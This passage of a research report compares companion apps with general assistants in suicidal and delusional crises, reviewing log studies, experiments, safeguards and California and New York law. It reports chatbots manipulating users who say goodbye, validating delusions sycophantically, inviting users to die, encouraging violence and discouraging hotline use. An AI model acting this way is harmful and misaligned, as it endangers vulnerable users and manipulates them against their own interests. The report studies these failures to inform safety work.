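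One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The user had professed love for it and believed that AI was conscious and that OpenAI was committing genocide. In their summary of the case, the researchers don't indicate whether the chatbot presented death as a way to be together. They labeled declarations of love, but not invitations to die like the one "Pierre" received from Eliza.

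The logs also include threats to other people. One user threatened to kill employees of an AI company that he blamed for the death of his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested resurrecting her first and, if he still wanted revenge, taking it with her beside him. This response is closer to Sarai's acceptance of Jaswant Singh Chail's plan than to anything in Stein-Erik Soelberg's public chats.

The chatbot discouraged violence in response to 16.7% of the 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 17% in one place and a third in another. Both may be too high, because raters confirmed only three of the ten labels they checked for that behavior.

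### When the user says goodbye

Conversations in these logs also continued, on average, more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at the same point. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to turn romantic.

An experiment can separate these possibilities better than logs can. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 goodbyes to each of six companion apps and looked for replies that used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user from leaving, such as "You're leaving already?"

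PolyBuzz did this in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a companion app built for well-being, never did it. The headline average of 37% leaves out Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

GPT-4o played the user in these farewells, making four exchanges of small talk with a real app before each goodbye, although the abstract describes the farewells as real. The researchers also used real conversation logs to check whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all, and found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, depending on the source.

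They then had about 1,160 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion that ran on GPT-4. When a participant said goodbye, the companion gave one of six fixed replies. People sent an average of 0.2 further messages after a neutral reply and 3.6 after a hint that the companion had one more thing to say. Curiosity, but not enjoyment, helped explain this effect. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

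De Freitas and colleagues did not test a general assistant, so their results can't show that only companion apps try to keep users from leaving. No one in these chats was in crisis, either. In a crisis, a plea to stay could help or harm. It might delay a suicidal user who is about to act, and Dany pleaded with Setzer in much this way. It might also delay a teenager who is leaving the chat to talk to a parent.

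### Replies to suicidal messages

Real logs contain few explicit statements of suicidal intent. Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 messages that expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and only three of the 19 users sent five or more.

The chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings after 66.2% of these messages and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4%. The second figure is lower than general assistants' referral rates in simulated crises, but a simulated conversation counted if a referral appeared anywhere in it, which is an easier standard to meet than one applied to every message.

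Gemini judged that the chatbot had encouraged or helped with self-harm after 9.9% of the suicidal messages, or about seven. If only three in ten of those labels are right, as in the checked sample, the true number is about two. There are too few messages for either number to give a dependable failure rate, but even two such replies could be disastrous for the people who received them.

In the transcripts that Chu and colleagues studied, GPT-4.1 gave about 73 referrals, Replika about 17 and Character.AI about 13. If half of all turns were replies, GPT-4.1 gave roughly ten referrals per 1,000 replies, Character.AI four and Replika one. This order matches the simulated tests, but the users of the three products were not equally distressed, and a few very long Replika transcripts lower its rate.

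### What people with suicidal thoughts report

Neither set of logs shows how the conversations affected users. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half reported suicidal thoughts in the past year.

Of these users, 71.3% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both, so most were not using a chatbot for lack of professional care. The most common reason for using one, which 62.4% gave, was that they did not want to burden or worry another person. Only 30.7% said they couldn't afford professional support.

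Three-quarters of participants found the conversations helpful often or very often, and 3% found them harmful often or very often. Participants with suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit as the other participants. Of the 107 who considered help in staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges very or extremely important, 65 said AI provided it often or almost every time.

The reported harms were less evenly spread. Over half of participants (54%) said a chatbot had at some point encouraged something harmful, discouraged them from talking to other people or reinforced an ungrounded belief. The share was 44.1% among people without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% among people with them, and 90.5% among the 21 who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. Heavier use did not explain the pattern. People in more danger may raise subjects that chatbots handle badly, or they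 may be quicker to notice a bad reply.

One participant in six said that AI was their only support, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts. The survey can't show whether chatbots had displaced other people in their lives or whether they already lacked support.

Participants answered from memory, and the results leave out people who had died or were too ill to take part. The researchers also did not separate one chatbot from another, so the results can't be used to compare companion apps with assistants. There is stronger evidence that some purpose-built therapy chatbots help. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which people who used one had a greater reduction in symptoms than people on a waiting list. But Varadarajan and colleagues point out that such trials tend to leave out people in acute crisis.

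The survey also gives a reason to be careful about using referrals as a measure of safety. A chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support to 89.1% of participants, and nearly all of them approved. Yet people who received this suggestion more often were no more likely to report contacting a professional. Suggestions to talk to a friend or relative were associated with about twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. That might be because the advice works, or because chatbots give it to people who have mentioned having friends.

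Participants also ranked possible replies to someone who says he is thinking of killing himself. Those without suicidal thoughts clearly preferred replies that offered crisis resources or a connection to a human. Those with two or more signs of high risk had almost no preference between these and replies that continued the conversation. Some people had concrete reasons to fear being referred to professionals. One participant said that if she were admitted to a hospital, nobody could look after her husband, who has Alzheimer's disease.

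## Does the difference come from the product, the model or the user?

Most general assistants gave fewer harmful replies than companion apps in simulated crises, but those tests compared finished products. Replika and ChatGPT differ in their instructions, models, training and customers, and any of these could explain the gap. The underlying model seems to matter a great deal, because companion instructions make some models much less safe but barely affect the safety of others. Differences between users can't explain the whole gap.

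### Six possible causes

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Instructions to stay in character | The same model becomes less safe when it plays a companion, and an assistant playing a lover fails in the same way |
| Tuning for time spent | Harmful replies tend to prolong the conversation, even without a persona |
| Sycophancy learned from user ratings | Both kinds of chatbot go along with the user's harmful ideas but rarely introduce their own |
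| A weaker underlying model | The gap disappears when both products run on the same model |
| Stored memory | Either product becomes less safe once it has notes about the user |
| Different users | The gap disappears when the same people use both products |

These causes can also affect one another, because a difference between users can become a difference between models. If lonely people choose companion apps and rate clinging replies highly, a company that trains on those ratings will end up with a model that produces more of them.

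### The confound of time

The five central cases cannot show whether the difference comes from the type of product or the generation of the model. The companion cases date from 2021 to early 2024, and both ChatGPT cases date from 2025. Because these periods do not overlap, statistical adjustment cannot separate the two explanations.

In the case of "Pierre", for example, the chatbot Eliza ran on GPT-J, an early open model. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023) describes how users created characters on the Chai app by choosing keywords such as "bubbly" or "intelligent", which then shaped the replies. Eliza's messages about "Pierre" joining it in paradise could have come from such a persona, from GPT-J or from Chai's own tuning.

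Changes in models over time could also make some harmful behaviors less common and others more common. Older models probably had less training in how to handle a crisis, which would make them more likely to openly invite a user to die. They were also less capable, so they would have been worse at giving practical help or designing a test for a suspicious printer. Time alone could therefore roughly account for romance in the early cases and practical help in the later ones. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, a recent model, allegedly urged Jonathan Gavalas to join it in death, so this behavior does not seem limited to older models.

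In the CompanionSafe test by Liao and colleagues, all ten models played the same characters, so the results show how much the model alone can matter. Averaged over four conversation lengths, the older GPT-4o mini was unsafe almost ten times as often as GPT-5.6 Luna. If a companion app ran on the older model and an assistant on the newer one, the app would look far more dangerous even if both had the same instructions. Newer models are not always safer, though, since Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite, a 2026 model from ByteDance, was unsafe in 40.6% of conversations.

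Testing both kinds of product in the same year, as in the simulated crises, only partly controls for differences between their underlying models. A small companion company may still be running an older or cheaper model while OpenAI offers its latest.

### Sixteen character platforms

Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, tested 16 services where users can talk to thousands of characters, including Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie. They left out apps like Replika, which are built around one private companion. On each platform, they picked the 100 most popular characters and 100 others, and asked each group 5,000 risky questions, 50 per character. They asked each question in a new chat, and an automated judge rated the answers.

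On average, the platforms answered 65.1% of the questions unsafely, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models. Even the safest platform, LoveScape, answered about 39% unsafely, while every general-purpose model was below 25%.

The general-purpose models had no persona, so this gap combines the effect of playing a character with the effects of each platform's model, tuning and filters. The questions covered topics such as fraud, crime and dangerous information, and none of the 16 categories was specifically about suicide. The results show how readily these characters go along with harmful requests, which is only part of what matters in a crisis.

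Comparing characters on the same platform helps narrow down the cause, because they presumably share a model in most cases. Characters who were the user's friend had an unsafe-answer rate 4.2 percentage points below their platform's average, while enemies were 8.2 points above it and paramours 7.2. The gap is about 12 points between friends and enemies, and about 23 between humble and cruel characters. Both are much smaller than the 47-point gap between the platforms and the general-purpose models. A typical friend character would still answer about 61% of the questions unsafely.

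Most of the gap therefore seems to come from something a platform's characters share. That could be the model, its tuning, weak filters or playing any character at all. Small model size alone is probably not enough to cause the gap, since the general-purpose group included Mistral 7B, a small open model.

Popular characters were less safe than the others on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. Wei and colleagues conjecture that strict safety measures might make characters less appealing, which would give companies a reason to avoid such measures. But users may enjoy talking to villains, in which case the pattern comes from their choices and not from companies tuning characters to increase the time users spend with them.

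### One model with different instructions

*The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (Lalwani and Salam, 2026) comes closest to directly testing companion instructions. Lalwani and Salam sent 80 invented messages to six models, each under three system prompts. One prompt was empty, one told the model to be a supportive, empathetic and friendly AI companion, and one told it to make the user feel deeply understood and to "strongly validate" the user's feelings. GPT-4o graded all 1,440 replies, and the researchers checked a tenth by hand.

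| Average score, out of 2 | Empty prompt | Supportive companion | Strongly validating companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing risk | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.26 |
| Suggesting human or professional help | 1.26 | 1.16 | 0.75 |
| Declining unsafe requests | 1.44 | 1.39 | 1.07 |
| Empathy | 1.69 | 1.85 | 1.84 |

The friendly companion prompt made replies more empathetic with almost no loss of safety. The strongly validating prompt made replies much less safe and no more empathetic than the friendly one did. When a user who had gone days without speaking to anyone asked for encouragement to continue, several models praised the user's independence, and one suggested aiming for 30 or 40 days.

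The effect also depended on the model. Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen became much less safe under the validating prompt, while Claude and MiniMax stayed about as safe as before. A well-trained model can therefore stay safe under companion instructions, at least in a single reply. This may not hold in longer conversations, since a newer MiniMax model in the CompanionSafe test was unsafe in 2.6% of one-turn conversations but 18.5% of seven-turn ones.

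Lalwani and Salam's experiment is about warmth and validation. It did not test suicidal messages, and its prompts gave the companion no name, no history with the user and no instruction to stay in character. It therefore can't show whether a model would continue a romantic roleplay or refer a suicidal user to crisis services.

Training a model to be warm or to play characters can have a similar effect. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five models to sound warmer, and their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warm versions were also 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs, according to a summary by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026). In *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), role-play training lowered the average safety score of a small Llama model from 95.1 to 83.3 out of 100.

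None of these experiments rewarded a model for keeping people talking. Tuning models to increase the time users spend with them is a plausible explanation, and most of the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested tried to delay users who said goodbye. But there is little direct evidence for this explanation, and better evidence would probably have to come from the companies' training records.

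### When an assistant turns into a companion

A model can also start acting like a companion without being instructed to. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studied the activations of three open models, which are the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. It found a direction in these numbers that separates the model's usual assistant persona from other characters. It then ran the models without a system prompt in conversations of up to 15 turns, with other AI models playing the users.

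The models stayed close to the assistant persona during coding and writing tasks but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations. The user's latest message predicted how close the model would be to that persona, explaining 53–77% of the variation. Emotional confessions were among the messages that moved it furthest away.

In one conversation, a user who had confided a traumatic experience told the model Qwen that they would never talk to anyone else. Qwen promised to be with the user forever. The researchers then replayed the same user messages while keeping Qwen's activations within the assistant's normal range. Qwen still offered support, but this time it pointed the user toward other people.

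Because the user's messages stayed the same, the replay is good evidence that the persona caused some of the harm. But it covers only a few selected conversations, and none of the three models was among the most advanced. If ChatGPT works similarly, this could help explain how it began as a homework tool for Adam Raine and came to act as his closest confidant. The cause would then be partly what he told it and partly that the model left its assistant role too easily.

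### User ratings and the April 2025 update

The best-documented case of sycophancy caused by training involves a general assistant. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

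OpenAI had added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and several other changes combined to weaken the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, a few expert testers felt the model was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, so the company released it. It began withdrawing the update on April 28 and finished about a day later.

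This update can't explain either of the two central ChatGPT cases. Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released it, and Stein-Erik Soelberg's chats became increasingly delusional only after OpenAI withdrew it. The older version may have been sycophantic too, since OpenAI says it had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. The episode shows that a company can accidentally make an assistant more sycophantic and that users may not object.

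Instructions can also partly offset training. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt on the Sunday night before the withdrawal and says this reduced much of the harm, although the model was still the same.

People's preference for agreement may be weaker than this episode suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human ratings. In one of them, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%. In another, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference was for agreeing with true claims, which is the right response.

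The preference for agreeable replies also depended on who rated them. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena favored agreeable replies by 23.4 percentage points, while paid raters from five countries, in a project designed to capture diverse values, slightly favored less agreeable ones. A company that trains a model on its own customers' ratings may therefore get a different model from one that hires a varied group of raters.

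Makers of companion apps, including Chai, and makers of general assistants have both trained models on human feedback. Sycophancy learned from ratings therefore better explains what the products have in common, such as telling both Jaswant Singh Chail and Soelberg that they were sane, than how they differ.

### What memory adds

Memory can make a model more agreeable even in a new conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a message that called for disagreement, sometimes with a one-paragraph profile of the user placed before it. On average, the profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus.

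Another person's profile had little effect, and a long conversation about math, science and coding lowered the rate slightly. Length alone therefore did not make these models more sycophantic, which suggests that drift in long conversations depends on the topic.

The effect also varied by model in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), where memory profiles were associated with 16–45% more sycophantic agreement in three models but with no significant change in GPT-5.1. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models were more sycophantic when given notes extracted from past chats than when given the chat history itself. Perhaps the notes record a user's belief but leave out the doubts around it.

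Memory is unlikely to explain the gap between character platforms and general-purpose models, because Wei and colleagues started a new chat for every question. Memory may matter more for people who use either kind of product for months.

### Do different people choose different products?

Vulnerable teenagers seem to be drawn to a companion's manner. Kim and colleagues also asked the children in their experiment which chatbot they would rather use. Of the 253 who gave a clear answer, 66.8% preferred the one that spoke as a caring friend, 13.8% preferred the plainer one and the rest liked both equally.

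Children who preferred the friend-like chatbot had worse family relationships than those who preferred the plainer one, scoring 46.6 against 51.9 on a scale where 50 is average and most people score between 40 and 60. They were also more anxious, at 51.3 against 44.9, though not significantly more depressed. If such children choose companion apps, more crises will come up in conversations on those apps even if the apps' replies are no worse. But many of the children must have used both kinds of product, since 90% had used ChatGPT and 58% had used a companion app.

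The difference can't come entirely from which users choose which product, because it also appears when every product is tested with the same simulated users in crisis. In MIRROR-Eval, Liao and colleagues found that companion apps did worse than general assistants with all six simulated users at both stages of crisis, with 1.6 to 4.8 times as many harmful instances.

The type of user did affect the kind of harm, though. Reserved men received more shaming replies, while elderly bereaved users received more replies that made death attractive or presented the chatbot as a replacement for people. If bereaved people tend to choose Replika and students tend to choose ChatGPT, the two products could appear to fail in different ways even if they ran on the same software.

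### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could separate several of these causes by testing one model under eight conditions, combining two prompts, two memory settings and two conversation lengths. Half of the conversations would use a plain assistant prompt, and half would use a companion prompt that gives the model a name and a romantic relationship with the user and tells it never to leave the fiction. Memory would be either off or on, with the same saved notes whenever it was on. The crisis would come after either five messages or 200.

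The same scripted users would appear in all eight conditions. Some would state a suicidal plan openly, some would write a veiled farewell, and others would ask the chatbot to confirm a delusion. Clinicians would rate the replies without being told which condition produced them, although endearments would often reveal the companion prompt.

The next table shows five possible results, using invented numbers. Each number is the percentage of conversations with a dangerous reply, averaged over early and late crises.

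| Assistant, no memory | Companion, no memory | Assistant, memory | Companion, memory | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 25 | Companion instructions |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 | Stored memory |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 40 | Instructions and memory reinforcing each other |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | The model or its training |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | None of these; real products differ in their models, tuning or users |

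In the third row, memory adds 5 points for the assistant but 30 for the companion. Examining memory or instructions alone would not reveal this difference.

If crises late in a conversation went worse than early ones under both prompts, drift over long conversations would be part of the cause. The companion might also do worse than the assistant early on but equally badly later. This is plausible because *The Assistant Axis* cites earlier research in which personas set by a system prompt faded within a few turns, and its own results show the assistant persona slipping in emotional conversations. The type of product would then matter most in short conversations, and the short tests run so far would exaggerate the difference for long-term users like Raine and Sewell Setzer.

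Researchers would then need to repeat the whole experiment with other models. Comparing an old model with a new one would show the effect of model generation. To separate the effects of tuning for time spent and tuning on ratings, researchers could train one copy of a model to prolong conversations and another to earn a thumbs-up. If a user said he wanted to stop chatting and call his sister, the first copy would probably try to keep him chatting, while the second would probably agree. If he said his sister was plotting against him, the copy trained on ratings would probably agree more often.

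A study would need about 435 conversations per prompt, 870 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in dangerous replies from 5% to 10% at the usual level of statistical significance. MIRROR-Eval had 960, so this is feasible. Detecting a 5-point difference between the two prompts in how much memory changes the rate of dangerous replies would take about four times as many conversations, roughly 3,500. The researchers would also need many different scripts, because they would learn little about other users by repeating the same few scripts thousands of times.

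Simulated users cannot show what happens when people choose a product for themselves. To study this, researchers could recruit volunteers who are not in crisis, randomly assign half to a companion or an assistant running on the same model, and let the other half choose between them. If the two chatbots' replies differed only among the people who chose, the difference would more likely come from the users than from the product.

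## Do the two kinds of product need different safeguards?

Most of the safeguards that matter in a crisis would serve both kinds of product, because either kind of chatbot can give out a suicide method, agree with a delusion or fail to bring in help. Limits on romance matter more for companion apps, whose makers sell characters that can profess love for the user. The companies' rules have begun to converge. Character.AI no longer lets minors chat freely with its characters, and OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT bar romantic language with teenagers.

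### Matching safeguards to behaviors

| Behavior | Safeguards aimed at it | Where the need is greatest |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic encouragement | Limits on romance and on talk of reunion after death; leaving the persona in a crisis | Companion apps, and assistants that play characters |
| Method assistance | Refusals that hold in long conversations | Both |
| Delusion validation | Switching to a safer model; limits on memory | Both |
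| Separation from other people | Rules against claiming to replace people; suggesting someone else to talk to | Both |
| Missing crisis referral | Hotline messages; alerts to a parent or chosen contact | Both, but companion apps refer users much less often |

Keeping minors off a product protects them from all five behaviors, but it does nothing for adults. Of the users in the three central companion cases, only Sewell Setzer was under 18.

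Breaking character helps only if the chatbot does not resume the role. Gemini told Jonathan Gavalas several times that it was a language model, then went back to playing his wife. A stronger safeguard would end role-play with every character for the rest of the day. That would annoy someone who was only writing a sad story, so the chatbot could first break character and ask whether the user is thinking about suicide.

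A narrow limit on romance would ban talk of reunion after death but let characters say they love the user. It would have blocked Eliza's last messages to "Pierre" but probably not Dany's request that Setzer come home, which mentioned neither death nor suicide. A ban on all romance would have prevented both, but it would also remove a feature many adults pay for.

Switching to a safer model, which OpenAI calls routing, depends on recognizing who is at risk. Suppose an older model gives dangerous replies to 10% of messages from users at risk and a newer one to 2%. If the software recognizes 80% of these messages and sends them to the newer model, the overall rate is

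0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%.

Retiring the older model would lower the rate to 2% without the software having to detect which users are in crisis. This could matter most for veiled messages like Setzer's, which a router is likely to miss.

Limiting memory is a harder choice. Notes about a user can make a model more agreeable and keep a delusion going, as they may have done for Stein-Erik Soelberg. But a company needs some record of earlier warning signs to recognize a crisis that develops over several chats. It could keep a separate record of risk for its safety software, and leave the persona and the user's unverified suspicions out of the notes it gives the model.

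### What the companies changed

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then it limited them to two hours a day, gradually lowering the limit. It also introduced age checks. The ban would have protected Setzer if the checks had worked, but it did not make the characters safe. In MIRROR-Eval, the simulated crises from mid-2026, all three Character.AI characters still gave many harmful replies.

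Some of the app's earlier characters were dangerous by design. Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls that Futurism found many characters devoted to suicide soon after Setzer's mother sued in 2024. Their profiles often advertised skill in suicide prevention, but their role-play romanticized suicide. One acted offended when a tester wanted human help, and discouraged the tester from contacting a hotline. A filter on users' messages would not fix such a character, so the company also has to review the characters it hosts.

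Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It is unclear how much the ban contributed, since the company had said minors made up less than 10% of its users, and it also faced lawsuits.

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls and began routing some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. In October it reported that its updated GPT-5 model met the company's standards in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5. It also estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. These are OpenAI's own tests of its models, so they do not measure how much routing helped or how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

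OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which would be about 800,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users. Retiring it probably made ChatGPT safer, since newer OpenAI models did much better in simulated tests. But the reported failures continued with the death of Mathias Habib two months later.

Google said in April 2026 that it had redesigned Gemini's crisis message so that a way to contact a hotline stays visible for the rest of the conversation. This addresses a weakness of one-time referrals, which a user can scroll past, but it would not stop Gemini from resuming a dangerous role-play while the message is displayed.

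The older companion apps made their best-known changes in 2023. Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play that February, around the time Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data because of risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In March, Luka restored the feature for users who had joined before the change. Chai added its hotline text after Pierre's death. Vice's test of Chai and MIRROR-Eval's test of Replika showed that neither change made the app safe in a crisis.

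### Did ChatGPT for Teens work?

The most detailed outside test of a company's safeguards covers ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and learning tools that OpenAI launched on August 18, 2026. OpenAI turns them on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Its rules for these users would suit a companion app equally well. Under them, the model must not suggest that it has feelings for the user, claim to be conscious, or take part in first-person sexual or violent role-play.

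The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* compares ChatGPT before and after the launch and finds that some protections got worse. The institute, part of Common Sense Media, used more than 4,000 prompts, repeating the same ones on the same kinds of accounts. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play. But it still talked like a friend when testers treated it like a person, and after the launch it missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals the institute thought it should have made.

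The repeated prompts make this a useful comparison, though other changes to ChatGPT during those weeks could have affected the results. Testing adult accounts at both times would have helped separate the effect of the teen features from that of a change in the underlying model. The institute receives some funding from AI companies, including makers of products it tests, and says it keeps full editorial control.

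Testers also checked the parental alerts. They explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The institute infers that the system relies on an account's history and not on how serious a message is.

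One reason to wait for more evidence is that false alarms are common when few users are at risk. Suppose that 0.15% of a million teenagers are at risk, the share OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT's weekly users, and that the software flags 90% of those at risk and 1% of the others. It would flag 1,350 teenagers at risk and 9,985 others, so about 12% of the alerts would be correct. If it waited for a second flag, and its errors were independent, it would flag 1,215 teenagers at risk and about 100 others, and about 92% of the alerts would be correct.

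In practice, errors aren't independent, since a teenager who writes dark fiction may set off false alarms repeatedly. Waiting for more evidence also fails a teenager who describes a suicide plan in a first conversation. A better system would send an explicit plan to a human reviewer at once and wait only when the signs are vague.

The alerts also depend on knowing who is a teenager. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would estimate users' ages from their behavior and other signals. The institute's testers registered some accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this, but over many days of testing the accounts never switched to the teen version.

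### Objections to taking companions away and watching chats

Withdrawing a companion can hurt the people a company wants to protect. After Replika's change in 2023, users described grief at losing a partner, and moderators of a large Replika forum posted suicide prevention resources. GPT-4o's users also protested when OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025, which suggests that people can become attached to an assistant in much the same way. The danger is greatest for people with no other support, including some of those Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed.

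Users' distress at losing a chatbot is a good argument against sudden changes but a weaker one against all changes, because it doesn't show that the chatbot was safe. A company can give notice, reduce access gradually and help users find other support before access ends. Character.AI gave minors about four weeks, and OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users about two weeks before its final retirement. Without data on how the users fared afterward, it is hard to say whether either period was long enough.

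Monitoring reduces privacy for users of both kinds of product. Users who know that a reviewer may read their messages might stop mentioning suicide, and the company would then miss the warning. An alert could also reach a parent who is causing the teenager's distress. Companies could let users choose another trusted adult in advance, an idea that OpenAI raised in August 2025, or they could alert someone without showing them the chats. Florida's attorney general objects that parents cannot see what their children tell ChatGPT, but many teenagers would consider this privacy a necessary protection.

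Stored chats can also end up with a different company. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, Brinsa writes that a bidder in Character.AI's bankruptcy offered $10 million for a package that included the app and its users' chat histories. The deal depended on transferring the records without asking users again. A company could reduce this risk by keeping a short safety record and deleting old chats, but families have needed full logs to learn what a chatbot wrote before a death.

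In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that bans and age verification are ineffective measures copied from social media policy and would cut children off from useful tools. The report, from a technology policy think tank, instead recommends parental controls, transparency and safeguards aimed at documented harms. A ban can be too broad, but the ChatGPT for Teens tests show that parental controls can fail too, and a teenager with an uninvolved parent may never have them.

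### Does a companion law cover ChatGPT?

California and New York both regulate companion chatbots but define them differently. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) with New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Basic definition | An AI system that replies to users in an adaptive, human-like way and is "capable of meeting a user’s social needs" | An AI system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user" |
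| Relationship features | "exhibiting anthropomorphic features" and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" | Remembers earlier sessions, asks "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" and sustains a dialogue on "matters personal to the user" |
| Exclusion most relevant to assistants | A bot "used only for" purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance | A system "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical assistance |
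| Covers ChatGPT? | Probably | Arguable |

California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do. ChatGPT writes in the first person and can remember users between chats, and some people use it as a companion. People also use it for much more than the purposes the definition excludes. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims concludes that a chatbot's purpose affects whether the law covers it only if an exemption applies. VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter, in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, also call the definition broad.

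OpenAI could reply that almost any fluent chatbot can meet some social need, so this reading would leave the word "companion" with little meaning. A court might accept that argument and read the definition more narrowly. But if the law covered only products sold as companions, its exclusion of customer service bots would be hard to explain, because those bots aren't sold as companions.

New York's definition depends more on design, and a product must have all three relationship features. ChatGPT's memory meets the first, and its long personal conversations can meet the third. It may not meet the second, because if a user says his dog has died and ChatGPT asks how he is coping, the question could count as a direct response to what he wrote. OpenAI could also point to the exclusion, though ChatGPT's marketing covers health, cooking and self-care as well as work. *New York's Safeguards for AI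 Companions Are Now in Effect*, by the law firm Manatt, calls this definition broad too, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* finds California's slightly broader.

A company might therefore fall outside New York's law just by stopping its chatbot from asking unprompted questions about feelings. The chatbot could still declare love, validate delusions or help with a suicide plan.

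The duties are less specific to companions than the definitions are. Both states require a protocol for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. New York's requirement, in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, has been in force since November 5, 2025, and California's since January 2026. This requirement could help users of companion apps more than users of assistants, because companion apps rarely gave referrals in simulated crises and assistants usually did. California's protocol must also prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, so it addresses method assistance.

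SB 243 adds duties toward users the company knows are minors. Among other things, the company must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. By March 2025, Adam Raine was using ChatGPT for almost four hours a day, so he would have received about one reminder a day, and only if those hours were continuous.

From July 2027, companies must also report to California each year how many crisis referrals they made. The reports can legally contain only that number and descriptions of the company's protocols, so they will not show how many users were at risk, how many got no referral or what the chatbot wrote next. A company might report more referrals because its detection improved, because it had more users in crisis or because the same people saw the notice repeatedly. If Raine's chats had fallen under this rule, the roughly 100 referrals that OpenAI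 describes could have made its protections look active.

People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Lawmakers in both states considered further changes in 2026. In July, the California Assembly's appropriations committee was considering *CA SB300*, which would amend the section containing these safety duties. Digital Watch's *New York passes child protection law targeting AI companion chatbots* describes a bill that restricts features likely to make minors emotionally dependent. Such a rule targets a behavior that both kinds of product have shown, but if it applies only to "companions", the same dispute over ChatGPT will return.

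### Do the states treat ChatGPT as a companion?

Federal and state officials have investigated both kinds of product together. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. The companies were Character Technologies, OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, xAI, Snap, Meta and Meta's subsidiary Instagram. The commission was using its power to study an industry, so it was not accusing any company of breaking the law.

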